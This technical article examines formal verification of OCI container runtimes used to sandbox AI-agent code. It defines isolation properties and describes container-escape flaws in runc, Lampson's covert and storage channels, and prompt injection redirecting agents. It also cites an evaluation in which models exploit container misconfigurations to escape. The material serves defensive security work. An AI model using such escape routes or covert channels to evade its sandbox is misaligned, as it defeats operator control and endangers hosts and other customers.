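# Hardening OCI container runtimes with formal methods to isolate AI-generated code

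## Container runtimes and the AI-generated code they run

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of files, processes, network and other resources. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, imposes this restriction. The host is the machine and operating system on which containers run, and all containers on a host share its kernel. To read a file, open a connection or start another process, a program must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. The container runtime, a small program with high privileges, builds each container and then starts the code inside it.

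AI agents now write some of that code. An agent is a large language model connected to tools, often including a shell or a Python interpreter. Operators commonly put the interpreter in a container so that a bad script can't damage anything outside it. If the runtime makes a mistake while it sets up the container, the script may reach host resources that it was not granted. This is called a container escape. Formal methods use mathematics to establish what a program can and cannot do. They can find mistakes that testing misses and, within stated assumptions, rule some of them out.

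The Open Container Initiative (OCI), a standards project, maintains the specification that most Linux container runtimes follow. An OCI runtime is a program that creates containers according to this specification. The OCI's announcement of *OCI Runtime Spec v1.3* (2025) lists runc, crun, youki, gVisor and Kata Containers among the implementations. Version 1.3.0 was still the newest in the OCI's *Release notices* in August 2026. The security company Quarkslab traces runc to libcontainer, a 2014 library for running processes in isolated environments. The OCI received libcontainer as a donation, and runc, a command-line wrapper around it, became the first runtime to follow the standard.

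runc is a Go program with a start-up stage in C. The C stage runs before the Go runtime starts its threads, because the kernel rejects some namespace changes from a multithreaded process. crun is written in C and youki in Rust. Unlike C, Go and Rust prevent most memory errors. But no language prevents a program from opening the wrong file or leaving a file open too long, and the runc escapes described in later sections exploit mistakes of this kind.

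### From config.json to a running program

Developers and agent platforms usually use runc through a container engine such as Docker or a higher-level runtime such as containerd. They ask the engine to run an image, which is a packaged filesystem, and the engine unpacks it into what the specification calls a bundle. iximiuz Labs' *What Is a Standard Container* explains that a bundle consists of a mandatory config.json file and, usually, a directory holding the container's root filesystem. The engine then calls the OCI runtime with the bundle's location and a container identifier. config.json contains the command to run, the user to run it as, and the restrictions to impose.

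A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one kind of resource. The Linux manual's *namespaces(7)* lists eight kinds: mount points, process numbers, network devices, user and group numbers, hostnames, inter-process communication, clocks, and the root of the cgroup hierarchy. In a new process-number namespace, for example, the container's first process is number 1 and cannot see the host's processes. Under the Open Container Initiative's specification, a container inherits the runtime's namespace for every kind that config.json leaves out. The template that runc generated for Quarkslab in 2022 listed five kinds and left out the user namespace, so the root user inside that container had the same user number as the host's root user.

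Next the runtime assembles the filesystem. It attaches ("mounts") the root filesystem and then the other entries in config.json, in the order listed. Some of these are bind mounts, which make a host directory appear at a path inside the container. The runtime then calls pivot_root, a system call that makes the container's filesystem the top of the directory tree, and detaches the old tree. Until then, the process building the container can still reach the host's files. The specification also lets the engine register hooks, which are programs that run at fixed points, several of them before pivot_root.

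Control groups, or cgroups, let the kernel limit and monitor how much memory, processor time and other resources a group of processes uses, according to the Linux manual page *cgroups(7)*. They also control which devices a container may use. A cgroup can stop a runaway script from exhausting the host's memory, but it doesn't restrict which system calls the script can make to the shared host kernel.

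The runtime also restricts the process itself by dropping privileges that the container should not have. Linux once distinguished only between root and everybody else, but since version 2.2 it has divided root's powers into separate units called capabilities, which are listed in the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)*. The sample configuration in the documentation of the Open Container Initiative's *runc* keeps three capabilities, which let a process write to the audit log, send signals to processes regardless of who owns them, and use low-numbered network ports.

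The other restriction is the seccomp filter, a small program that the kernel runs on each system call to allow or refuse it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the filter can check the call's number and arguments but cannot follow a pointer into memory. A file path reaches the kernel as a pointer, so a filter can block opening files altogether but not opening one particular file. The documentation also states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" (an environment meant to confine untrusted code).

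The order of these last steps depends on the no_new_privs flag, which stops a process from gaining privileges later. A process without CAP_SYS_ADMIN can install a filter only after setting this flag. If the configuration leaves it unset, the runtime must therefore install the filter before dropping CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and the filter must permit the system calls that the remaining steps need.

The OCI runtime specification separates "create" from "start", so a container can exist before its program runs. Quarkslab's walkthrough shows both stages. After `runc create`, process 86087 on the test machine was `runc init`, already inside its new namespaces and waiting. The analysts used the pause to give the container a network interface, since runc doesn't configure one itself. After `runc start`, process 86087 was `/bin/sh`, the shell specified in `config.json`.

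The waiting process calls execve, and the kernel replaces its program but keeps its process number, namespaces, limits and filter. The kernel also keeps every file descriptor that the runtime has not closed or marked for closing. A file descriptor is a number through which a process uses a file or other object it has already opened. The Open Container Initiative specifies that only standard input, standard output and standard error stay open by default. When the program exits and the engine calls "delete", the runtime undoes what "create" did.

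If the runtime cannot apply a setting in config.json, it must report an error and create no container. However, if it cannot grant a capability listed in the configuration, it logs a warning and should continue. This exception is safe because the container ends up with fewer privileges than the configuration specifies.

### Why the runtime is both powerful and exposed

Nearly every step above needs privilege. According to the Linux manual, mounting, pivot_root, setting the hostname and creating most namespaces all require CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a capability that covers so many operations that it can plausibly be called "the new root". A process that holds it on the host can do most of what an administrator can. The ordinary examples in runc's documentation therefore begin with an instruction to run as root.

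Whoever built the image, often a third party, chose the contents of the root filesystem, including any symbolic links, which redirect to other paths. The runtime has to create directories, attach mounts and write settings inside that filesystem with host privileges. If it follows an unexpected link, it acts on a host file instead. Checking the path first does not prevent this if what the path refers to can change between the check and the use, a flaw called a path race. For example, two containers may share a directory, and code already running in one can alter it while the runtime is building the other. The same risk arises when an engine uses runc to run a second command in a running container, because the untrusted program has had time to alter the container's filesystem.

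The developers of runc offer an optional Rust library, libpathrs, for path safety, but say in their documentation that very few Linux distributions package it. Another mitigation is "rootless" mode, which an ordinary user can start. It depends on an exception in the kernel's rules that has let users create user namespaces without privilege since Linux 3.8. A mistake by a rootless runtime exposes only what that user could reach, which may still include source code and passwords but not the whole machine, though the container still shares the host's kernel.

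### Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

Sandboxes for untrusted programs on Linux fall into three main classes, and they differ in which kernel answers the program's system calls.

In an ordinary container, such as those built by runc, crun and youki, the host kernel handles the program's system calls. An engineer's blog post, shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), puts the number of system calls at roughly 340, backed by tens of millions of lines of C, and says that Docker's default seccomp filter blocks 40 to 50 of them. Namespaces, which the post calls "visibility walls", limit what a program can see, but a bug in the kernel code behind any permitted call can defeat them because the kernel itself implements them.

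gVisor puts a second kernel in between. This is an ordinary program, called the Sentry, written in Go and running without the processor privileges of a real kernel. It intercepts the container's system calls and answers most of them itself. A separate process handles file access on its behalf, and the Sentry asks the host kernel for only about 70 kinds of system call, by the same post's count. An attacker would normally have to find a flaw in the Sentry first and then a way out through that narrower set. The Sentry has had vulnerabilities of its own, and the interception slows down programs that do a lot of input and output.

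A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own guest kernel, built to start fast. Firecracker is one program for running microVMs. The processor's virtualisation features keep the guest's memory separate from the host's, and the guest interacts with the host through two much smaller pieces of software, the hypervisor and the virtual machine monitor. The hypervisor is the part of the host kernel that manages the virtualisation features. The virtual machine monitor is an ordinary process that sets up the machine and emulates a few simple devices for it. Each sandbox uses more memory and takes longer to start than a container.

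These classes can share one interface. Like runc, gVisor and Kata Containers (which runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines) implement the OCI specification, so an engine can call either of them instead of runc. An operator who distrusts the shared kernel can often switch runtimes without changing the images.

### Code that nobody has read

A tool runs an AI agent's script seconds after the model writes it, usually before anyone has looked at it. The usual argument for an ordinary container does not apply here, because it depends on the operator knowing the program, which a person wrote and another may have reviewed, so that the container guards against accidents. Each request to the agent also produces a different script, so the operator cannot study one program's behaviour and set permissions to match.

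An outsider may also have influenced the script. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) sets out a threat model for agents that manage clusters of machines. It starts from the premise that such an agent does not reliably tell instructions from data. Text in a log file, a support ticket or a tool description can therefore redirect the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The paper assumes that once an injection succeeds, the attacker controls everything the agent does next, including the code it writes. The threat model also covers cases where there is no attacker and the model makes a mistake. The paper reports no measurements, so it does not show how often either case occurs.

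How much hostility to assume depends on where the code runs. For a coding assistant on a developer's own laptop, according to shayon.dev, the realistic danger is an agent that is "mostly helpful but occasionally careless or confused", and limits on file and network access are enough to contain it. On a server that runs code for many customers, it is better to assume the code is hostile, because one hostile script among thousands can endanger the others. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that capable models can exploit known container misconfigurations when a tester prompts them to.

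Podala Narasimha recommends a fresh sandbox for each session, discarded afterwards, so that nothing leaks from one user to the next. The advice is sound, but at scale the runtime must constantly repeat the delicate sequence from "create" to execve alongside containers running untrusted code, so even rare timing errors become likely to occur. If a flaw causes harm in a fraction $p$ of container starts, and the starts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful start in $n$ is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at one in 10,000 and $n$ at 10,000, that is about 63 per cent. The risk is higher if an attacker can trigger the error deliberately.

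Some risks are outside the runtime's control. Even a perfectly confined script can send any secret it can read over an open network connection, and the engine or the cluster generally sets the rules for outgoing traffic.

### Specifications, tests and proofs

In formal methods, a specification states precisely what a program must and must not do, so that someone can check the program against it. The Open Container Initiative (OCI) document is a specification in a looser sense. It is written in English, with fixed meanings for capitalised words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY, and is ambiguous in places. For example, under an earlier edition, containers "MAY NOT access" devices outside a given list. That edition's table of defined words does not include "MAY NOT", which in English can either forbid an action or permit someone not to take it. The rationale that follows suggests a prohibition.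 Elsewhere, the text describes its definition of one kind of hook as "currently underspecified".

The document also differs in purpose from a security specification, because it mostly requires the runtime to apply the settings in config.json. A runtime that faithfully applies a configuration with hardly any namespaces complies, even though the resulting container is hardly isolated.

The rule about file descriptors is clear enough to show how the methods differ. Write $O$ for the set of descriptors open at the moment the container's program starts, and $P$ for any extra ones that the caller deliberately passed in. The rule is then

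$$O \subseteq \{0,1,2\} \cup P.$$

In the simple case where $P$ is empty, a runtime could obey the rule with a loop that closes every descriptor from 3 up to the highest possible number.

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the result. For example, a tester might start a few containers, list the open file descriptors in each and find only the three expected ones. This test takes little effort and exercises the real program on a real kernel, but it doesn't cover container starts that nobody tried, such as one in which an error halfway through left an unusual file open.

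Bounded model checking automatically checks every execution of a program up to a stated limit on size or steps. For example, if the limit is 16 descriptors beyond the standard three, and each may be open or closed at the start, there are $2^{16}$, or 65,536, starting situations. The tool translates the program and the rule into one logical formula and asks a solver for any situation that breaks the rule, so it doesn't have to run the situations one at a time. If the solver finds one, the developer gets a concrete failing example, which is often the most useful output. If it finds none, the rule holds for up to 16 descriptors, but a flaw that needs a seventeenth could still exist. Raising the limit to look for such flaws makes the formula larger.

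A deductive proof is a machine-checked argument that a program meets its specification for all inputs. The proof for the loop uses an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here, the invariant is that after $k$ passes, descriptors 3 to $k+2$ are closed. It holds before the first pass because the range is empty. Each pass closes the next descriptor and reopens none, so by induction the invariant holds when the loop ends, however many descriptors there are. A person, or increasingly a machine, has to find the invariant, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step.

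The phrase "reopens none" depends on an unstated assumption that no other thread of the runtime opens a file while the loop is running. If a second thread does, the invariant fails, so the proof must either cover every interleaving of the two threads or establish that there is no second thread. The proof also depends on the kernel closing a descriptor when asked. Proofs about runtimes have many such conditions, and a reader has to check them as closely as the theorem.

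The trusted computing base of an isolation claim is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. For an agent platform, Podala Narasimha lists the cluster's control software, the kernel and container runtime on each machine, the policy engines, the gateway through which tools act, and the service that issues identities. A proof about the runtime would replace an assumption about its behavior with a proven result, but it would add the proof checker and usually the compiler to the trusted computing base. Isolation for an ordinary container would still depend on the whole host kernel, while isolation for a microVM would depend mainly on the hypervisor, the virtual machine monitor and the processor.

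## The isolation properties a runtime should guarantee

A proof that a runtime isolates a program needs a definition of isolation, and seven properties make a workable one. Each property restricts a run, which is the sequence of states $t = t_0 t_1 t_2 \ldots$ that a host passes through while the runtime builds a container and the container's program executes. Let $e$ be the step at which execve loads the program.

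### A Python job with one writable directory

Suppose an agent has written a Python script that tidies a spreadsheet. The script needs Python, the spreadsheet and somewhere to save the result. It doesn't need a network. An engineer might configure its container like this:

```json
{
  "root": { "path": "rootfs", "readonly": true },
  "mounts": [
    { "destination": "/workspace", "type": "none",
      "source": "/srv/jobs/17",
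      "options": ["bind", "rw", "nosuid", "nodev"] }
  ],
  "process": {
    "user": { "uid": 1000, "gid": 1000 },
    "cwd": "/workspace",
    "env": ["PATH=/usr/bin:/bin"],
    "args": ["python3", "job.py"],
    "capabilities": {},
    "noNewPrivileges": true,
    "rlimits": [
      { "type": "RLIMIT_NOFILE", "soft": 1024, "hard": 1024 }
    ]
  },
  "linux": {
    "namespaces": [
      { "type": "mount" }, { "type": "pid" },
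      { "type": "network" }, { "type": "ipc" },
      { "type": "uts" }, { "type": "user" },
      { "type": "cgroup" }
    ],
    "resources": {
      "memory": { "limit": 536870912 },
      "pids": { "limit": 64 }
    }
  }
}
```

This abridged configuration omits the version number, the seccomp filter, the user ID mappings and system mounts such as `/proc`. The general settings follow *config.md* and the Linux settings follow *config-linux.md*, both from the copies of the OCI specification that the Linux distribution Debian ships with its packages. The bind mount makes the host directory `/srv/jobs/17` appear as `/workspace`, and the script can change no other host directory. The new network namespace contains no device that connects to the outside.

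### Files, privileges and the runtime's own writes

Property 1 is file confinement: every object that the container can open lies in the set that its configuration grants. Let $G$ be that set, made up of pairs of an object and a kind of access, and let $\mathrm{Open}_i$ be the pairs that the container's processes open at step $i$. Then, in every run,

$$\forall i \ge e:\ \mathrm{Open}_i \subseteq G.$$

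For the Python job, $G$ contains read access to the root filesystem, read and write access to everything under `/workspace`, and access to a few devices. The specification requires the runtime to supply `/dev/null`, `/dev/random` and several other devices whether or not config.json lists them, so the configuration file alone is not enough to determine $G$. $G$ also changes during the run, since it gains rights to each file the script creates in its workspace. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) handles such changes by defining access control so that each operation is checked against the table of rights in the state just before it.

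$G$ must contain objects, not paths, because a program could obey a rule about the path `/workspace/out.csv` and still open the wrong file through a path race. WaVe, a WebAssembly runtime covered in a later section, has been proved to satisfy a property of this kind.

Property 2 is that the program inherits no authority. When it starts, its descriptors, working directory and environment carry only what the configuration granted. Let $\mathrm{Held}_e$ be the objects that the process already holds at step $e$, each paired with its kind of access, $\mathrm{Env}_e$ its environment variables, and $E$ the variables listed in config.json:

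$$\mathrm{Held}_e \subseteq G \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Env}_e \subseteq E.$$

This is stricter than requiring that only descriptors 0, 1 and 2 stay open, because those three could still point at the wrong objects. For the Python job they should be pipes to the platform, so $G$ must include those pipes. The working directory matters too, because a process holds a reference to it much as it does to an open file, and a leftover reference to a host directory would still work after pivot_root. The environment needs its own clause because a platform's server often keeps passwords and access keys in environment variables, and a script can print any variable it receives.

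A proof of property 1 would not cover inherited descriptors, since a program never calls open on them. If both properties are met, everything the container holds is in $G$ by induction, because the set starts inside $G$ and each later open adds only members of $G$. The induction does not cover open descriptors that a process outside the container can send it over a socket. runc and NVIDIA's container toolkit have both violated property 2.

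Property 3 is that privileges never grow afterwards. Let $\mathrm{Priv}_i(p)$ be the privileges available to process $p$ at step $i$, meaning the users it can act as, the capabilities it can use and the system calls its filter permits. Let $\mathrm{Priv}_e$ be those of the first process when the program starts. For every process $p$ in the container,

$$\forall i \ge e:\ \mathrm{Priv}_i(p) \subseteq \mathrm{Priv}_e.$$

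This property compares a process's capabilities with those at the start of the program, not with those at the previous step. Linux distinguishes the capabilities a process is using from those it may switch on, and a careful program switches a capability off and on again as needed. A rule that compared each step with the previous one would forbid switching it back on.

The Python job starts as an ordinary user with no capabilities. Its image may still contain a set-user-ID program, which Linux normally runs with the rights of the file's owner, often root. The `noNewPrivileges` setting prevents the program from gaining those rights, and the `nosuid` mount option does the same for any program in the workspace. Both are optional, and a compliant runtime will still build the container if the engineer forgets them.

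Property 4 is host integrity: whatever the runtime writes on the container's behalf lands on the object that the configuration names. "Writes" here includes mounting, creating directories and changing a file's owner. For each such write $w$,

$$\mathrm{hit}(w) = \mathrm{named}(w),$$

where $\mathrm{hit}(w)$ is the object that changes and $\mathrm{named}(w)$ is the one that config.json designates. The difficulty is in $\mathrm{named}$. config.json contains paths, and a path picks out an object only from a given starting directory and at a given moment. For some fields the specification fixes the starting directory. For example, masked paths, which the runtime hides from the container, must be absolute paths in the container's own view. It doesn't fix the moment. A verifier has to choose one, and a sensible choice is before any untrusted program could have altered the filesystem.

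A weaker rule, that the runtime's writes stay inside the container's own filesystem, would protect the host's files but not the container's restrictions. If the runtime tries to cover a sensitive file in `/proc` but covers something else, no host file changes, yet the script can read what the engineer meant to hide. Path races in runc disclosed in November 2025 violated property 4.

### Noninterference and the confinement problem

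Property 5 is noninterference between containers: what one container does makes no difference to what another can observe. Take a run $t$ and remove everything that container $A$ did, leaving the rest as it was. Call the result $t \setminus A$. Container $B$ must observe the same in both:

$$\mathrm{obs}_B(t) = \mathrm{obs}_B(t \setminus A).$$

Noninterference comes from Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 work. If the Python job is $A$ and another customer's job is $B$, then $B$ must get the same results whether $A$ runs normally, crashes or never runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) states the property for all computations and all sequences of $A$'s actions. Two customers who distrust each other need it in both directions.

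As Clarkson and Schneider point out, the 1982 definition assumes a deterministic system, in which the same inputs always produce the same run. Linux isn't one, since the timing of interrupts and scheduling decisions varies. Generalised noninterference allows for this. Let $T$ be the set of all runs that the system can produce and $\mathrm{in}_A(t)$ the inputs that $A$ supplies in run $t$. For any two runs there must be a third that combines $A$'s side of one with $B$'s side of the other:

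$$\forall t_1, t_2 \in T\ \ \exists t_3 \in T:\ \mathrm{in}_A(t_3) = \mathrm{in}_A(t_1)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{obs}_B(t_3) = \mathrm{obs}_B(t_2).$$

$B$ then learns nothing about $A$, because whatever $B$ sees is compatible with anything $A$ might have done.

No ordinary container meets this definition if $\mathrm{obs}_B$ includes time. The Python job competes with its neighbours for the processor and the disk, and a neighbour can measure how much its own work slows down. A verifier may be able to prove a weaker property by leaving time out of $\mathrm{obs}_B$, but the timing leak remains.

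*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described this leak and several others. Lampson asked how a customer could use someone else's program, which he called a service, without the service passing the customer's data to its owner. On an agent platform, the customer is the person who owns the spreadsheet, the service is the script, and the service's owner is whoever slipped an instruction into the agent's input. Lampson thought that programmers already knew well enough how to block unauthorised access, so he focused on what could still leak afterwards and sorted the leaks into three kinds.

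Storage channels are places that the service can write to and an unconfined program can read, such as a temporary file. One of his examples needs only permission to read. If the system refuses to open a file for reading and writing at the same time, a program can tell whether another has the file open. The service can then send a stream of bits using three files, one for data and two to keep time. Linux allows programs to lock files that they have opened only for reading, so two jobs that share a read-only dataset could signal in a similar way. This would violate property 5 without violating property 1.

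Legitimate channels carry information the owner is supposed to get. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, which can encode a few bits or tens of bits even in a restricted format. Covert channels, in his narrow sense, are effects that nobody intended for communication, such as the load a program places on the machine. The service can send data by varying its ratio of computing to input and output while another program watches the machine's performance. The channel is noisy, but Lampson observed that a suitable code gets the message through as long as the effect isn't zero.

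Lampson considered total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, including the operating system, but dismissed it as impractical. Under his transitivity rule, if a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, that program must be confined too. Under masking, the customer determines everything that the service feeds into legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the service down or adding pointless disk accesses. Enforcement could take substantial resources, so Lampson suggested a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage: bounding the capacity of the covert channels.

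A time limit caps how much data a channel can leak. If a channel carries one bit per second and the engine stops the Python job after a minute, at most 60 bits get out, which is less than half of a 128-bit encryption key. In an hour, the same channel could leak 28 such keys.

According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably. One idea was to show each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity, though users also have a sense of time from outside the system. A Linux time namespace shifts a container's clocks by a fixed offset without changing their speed, so it doesn't provide this kind of virtual time.

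The runtime can close some storage channels when it builds the container by giving the job its own inter-process communication namespace and sharing no directories. The file-lock and load channels run through the kernel, so tests of property 5 also have to examine the kernel.

### Resource limits and network reach

Property 6 bounds the container's use of resources. If $L_r$ is the limit for resource $r$ and $\mathrm{use}_r(i)$ is the container's use of it at step $i$, then

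$$\forall i\ \ \forall r:\ \mathrm{use}_r(i) \le L_r.$$

The Python job may use 512 mebibytes of memory and 64 tasks, including threads. Its limit of 1,024 open files applies to each process, so the whole container can have at most $64 \times 1{,}024$, or 65,536, files open. Sidero Labs' *OCI Base Runtime Specification*, which documents the company's Talos operating system, explains that the OCI default is unset and that containers inherit Talos's own limit of 1,048,576. Without the job's own limit, the same 64 tasks could open about 67 million files on Talos.

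The job can still fill a disk. The Linux settings can limit memory, processor time and the speed of disk access, but not how much a container stores. An in-memory filesystem accepts a size option, but `/workspace` is an ordinary host directory, so the engineer has to put it on a filesystem with a quota. Property 6 also depends on property 4. A runtime may give a container ownership of its own cgroup, and according to the specification, changing the owner of too many files there may let the container raise its own limits, but the rule against changing the owner of other files is only a SHOULD NOT.

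Property 7 limits the network. The container may contact only listed endpoints, where an endpoint is an address, a port and a protocol. Let $N$ be the list and $\mathrm{Contact}_i$ the endpoints that the container contacts at step $i$:

$$\forall i \ge e:\ \mathrm{Contact}_i \subseteq N.$$

For the Python job, $N$ is empty, and the runtime can arrange this alone by creating the network namespace and moving no device into it. (The job could still reach a host program through a socket file in `/workspace`, because a network namespace doesn't isolate sockets that have a path in the filesystem.) If $N$ is not empty, a firewall or proxy has to enforce it, because config.json has no field for permitted endpoints. Its `network` setting only labels packets and gives them priorities. Version 1.3 of the specification added `netDevices`, which the Open Container Initiative announced as a way to list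 host network devices to move into a container. The runtime must keep each device's permanent global addresses and switch it on, but the setting doesn't cover routing, name lookup or filtering. A proof of property 7 therefore has to include the firewall or proxy.

Suppose the script needs an extra Python package, and the engineer adds the company's package mirror to $N$. Property 7 still holds if the script contacts only the mirror. But the allowlist restricts only the first hop, so if the mirror forwards requests, or has a flaw that lets the script take control of it, the script can reach whatever the mirror can reach. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, the engineer must either trust each listed service not to help the script or confine that service too. Even a service that only stores what it receives is a storage channel if an outsider can read from it.

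A shorter list reduces this risk, as does a proxy that permits only particular requests, such as downloading one named package, instead of all traffic to an address. Neither removes the risk, since the script can attack the proxy itself.

### Checking one run or comparing two

Properties 1 to 4, 6 and 7 are safety properties. A safety property forbids something bad, and any run that violates it does so at a definite step. For example, a monitor that records the Python job's connections could show when the job contacted an unlisted address. Clarkson and Schneider write $P$ for the set of acceptable runs, and a system whose set of runs is $T$ satisfies the property when $T \subseteq P$. Proofs use an invariant, as in the earlier loop that closes descriptors.

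Noninterference doesn't fit this scheme because whether a run is acceptable depends on whether the system has another, matching run. Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties. A hyperproperty $\mathbf{H}$ is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its set of runs, and a system with runs $T$ satisfies it when $T \in \mathbf{H}$. A recording of a single run can't show that the Python job influenced its neighbour. A tester has to run the neighbour with and without the job, then decide whether any difference came from the job or from chance.

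Ordinary tools can often make the comparison by self-composition. The verifier treats two copies of the system as one larger system and checks an invariant about the pair, such as "$B$ has seen the same in both copies". Schneider reports in *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* that this lets existing tools for TLA, a logic engineers use to check industrial designs, verify hyperproperties that express security conditions. Pairing the copies squares the number of starting situations. The descriptor example goes from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion, though a solver need not go through the pairs one at a time.

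The cost also depends on the form of the property. Observational determinism, one of the examples that Finkbeiner gives, requires that any two runs with the same visible input $l$ show the observer the same output $o$ at every step:

$$\forall t, t' \in T:\ l(t) = l(t')\ \Rightarrow\ \forall i:\ o_i(t) = o_i(t').$$

For a finite model, checking this is about as hard as finding a path through a graph. Generalised noninterference is harder because the checker must establish that for every pair of runs there exists a suitable third. Its complexity class is PSPACE, whose hardest problems take exponential time with every known algorithm. Each further switch between "for all" and "there exists" adds another exponential.

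Verifiers usually prove a property of a simple model, then show that the program refines the model, meaning that the model allows everything the program does. This is sound for safety properties but not for all hyperproperties. In Clarkson and Schneider's counterexample, a system can output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A program that always outputs the secret bit refines this system but reveals the secret. A runtime could leak information in the same way. Suppose the model allows any unused number for a container's scratch directory, but the program always takes the next one. A job that can see its number then learns how many containers other customers have started.

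Clarkson and Schneider prove that refinement does preserve safety hyperproperties, of which observational determinism is one. It would be the convenient property to aim for, except that Linux's scheduling makes it false for most useful choices of $o$. A more modest approach is to prove that nothing $A$ can write is something $B$ can read:

$$\mathrm{Write}_A \cap \mathrm{Read}_B = \varnothing.$$

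A verifier can check this property within single runs. The property rules out storage channels, but only if the list of objects includes every lock, counter and table that the kernel keeps. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### What the OCI specification forbids

Most of the OCI specification's binding rules cover what the runtime must set up. Most of its prohibitions concern the runtime's own behavior. For instance, "delete" must not remove resources that the container did not create. A failed operation must leave the environment as it was before the attempt, apart from trivial changes such as log entries. This rule provides a useful part of property 4, but only for failed operations.

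Only a few of the specification's rules require the runtime to prevent a container from doing something. For example, if config.json marks the root filesystem as read-only, it must be read-only inside the container. The ambiguous "MAY NOT" about access to unlisted devices is still in the text that Debian ships with crun 1.24. Elsewhere, the specification describes isolation without explicitly requiring it. The entry for PID namespaces, for instance, describes what Linux does: processes in a container "will only be able to see" others in the same container or namespace.

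The descriptor rule has the same weakness. A runtime complies if it satisfies every MUST, REQUIRED and SHALL, and the sentence stating that only three descriptors stay open by default contains none of these words. On a strict reading, a runtime that leaked a descriptor for a host directory to the Python job could still comply. The Linux settings come closest to property 5 with a remark that a runtime MAY check whether a cgroup is fit for purpose, because operations on one container could otherwise affect others.

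Conformance mostly means implementing features. runc's *Spec conformance* lists three features from spec version 1.3.0 and earlier that one branch of runc still lacks: a seccomp flag, a clarified rule for Intel's cache controls, and failing when a certain hook fails. Implementing all three would not establish any of the seven properties.

If the engineer deletes `{ "type": "network" }` from the Python job's configuration, a compliant runtime must run the job in the runtime's network namespace, which is normally the host's. A theorem about isolation therefore needs a condition on `config.json` as well as on the runtime. For this job, the condition must require `config.json` to contain that line.

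## Leaked file descriptors and inherited environments in runc and NVIDIA's toolkit

A careful config.json does not help if the runtime gives the container something that isn't in the file. runc did this in two vulnerabilities that its maintainers disclosed in 2019 and 2024. In 2025 the security company Wiz reported a leak in the opposite direction, in which settings from a container image reached a privileged host program in NVIDIA's toolkit for running containers on GPUs. Each vulnerability has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and a severity score out of 10.

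### The host's runc binary

To run a command in a container, a runc process enters the container's namespaces and then calls execve to replace itself with that command. Between those two steps, the process runs inside the container, but its program file belongs to the host. Linux provides a link to every process's program file, and code already in the container could use that link to reach the host's copy of runc.

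Sarai (2019), in *CVE-2019-5736*, announced that every version of runc had a flaw that let a malicious container overwrite the runc binary and so run its own code as root on the host. Sarai, one of runc's maintainers, gave the flaw a severity score of 7.2 and credited its discovery to Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Popławski. The operator only had to run a command, even a harmless one, as root in a container that the attacker had built or had been able to write to. An agent platform that runs one script after another in a long-lived container does this routinely.

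runc's developers had trusted their own process to pass through the container without exposing anything. Property 1, file confinement, failed because the container could write to an object outside $G$, the set of objects and kinds of access that its configuration grants. The mistake wasn't peculiar to runc. Sarai found a similar flaw in LXC, another container system, and the developers of Apache Mesos reported that theirs was vulnerable too.

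The default rules in AppArmor, a kernel module that restricts what programs may access, did not stop the attack. User namespaces blocked it when the host's root user was not mapped into the container, because the container's root user then had no permission to write to the binary. The Python job from the previous section has a user namespace and runs as an ordinary user, so with such a mapping it would not have exposed the host.

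To fix this, runc copies its own binary into a sealed file in memory and enters the container from that copy. The kernel blocks any further change to a sealed file. But each container start needs its own copy. The binary is about 14 megabytes, according to the release notes in Dependabot's *Bump github.com/opencontainers/runc from 1.4.2 to 1.5.0* (2026), so 100 simultaneous copies would take about 1.4 gigabytes. The developers therefore tried several alternatives, which runc's *Changelog* records.

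| Defence | Introduced | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed copy | February 2019 | Run from a sealed copy in memory | Remains as a fallback |
| runc-dmz | 1.2.0-rc.1, April 2024 | Pass through an extra program of about 8 kilobytes, so that only this program needs a copy | Removed in 1.2.1, November 2024 |
| memfd-bind | 1.2.0-rc.1, April 2024 | Keep one shared copy in memory, held by a permanent background process | Removed in 1.5.0-rc.1, March 2026 |
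| Overlay | 1.2.0, October 2024 | Run the binary through overlayfs, a filesystem that layers directories, so that the container cannot change the original | Used where privileges and the kernel allow |

runc-dmz had compatibility problems with capabilities and with SELinux, another access-control module, so users had to switch it on themselves. The defence also had bugs of its own. In rare cases the Go runtime could overwrite the descriptor for the copied binary, and an error in a fallback stopped containers from starting on some systems. In 2025 the developers dropped one of the seals because it misbehaved on older kernels and, according to runc, had never been necessary. A precise statement of what the seals had to guarantee might have shown that earlier.

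### A host directory left open

CVE-2024-21626 affected runc from version 1.0.0-rc93 to 1.1.11 and has a severity score of 8.6. According to the project's advisory in OSV's *GHSA-xr7r-f8xq-vfvv* (2024), runc accidentally left several file descriptors open in `runc init`, the process that becomes the container's program, including one for `/sys/fs/cgroup`, the host directory through which runc manages cgroups.

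runc did mark its descriptors so that the kernel would close them during execve. However, as the Open Container Initiative told vendors, the descriptor was still open when runc set the working directory. If the configured path led through that descriptor, the container's program started with a working directory on the host and could reach the host's files from there. The kernel then closed the descriptor, but the working directory kept its own reference.

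The developers assumed that once pivot_root had given the process a new root, no change of directory could take it outside the container. Property 2, that the program inherits no authority, failed because the working directory was not in $G$. The narrower OCI rule about descriptors still held because only the expected descriptors were open when the program started, so a test that listed them would have passed.

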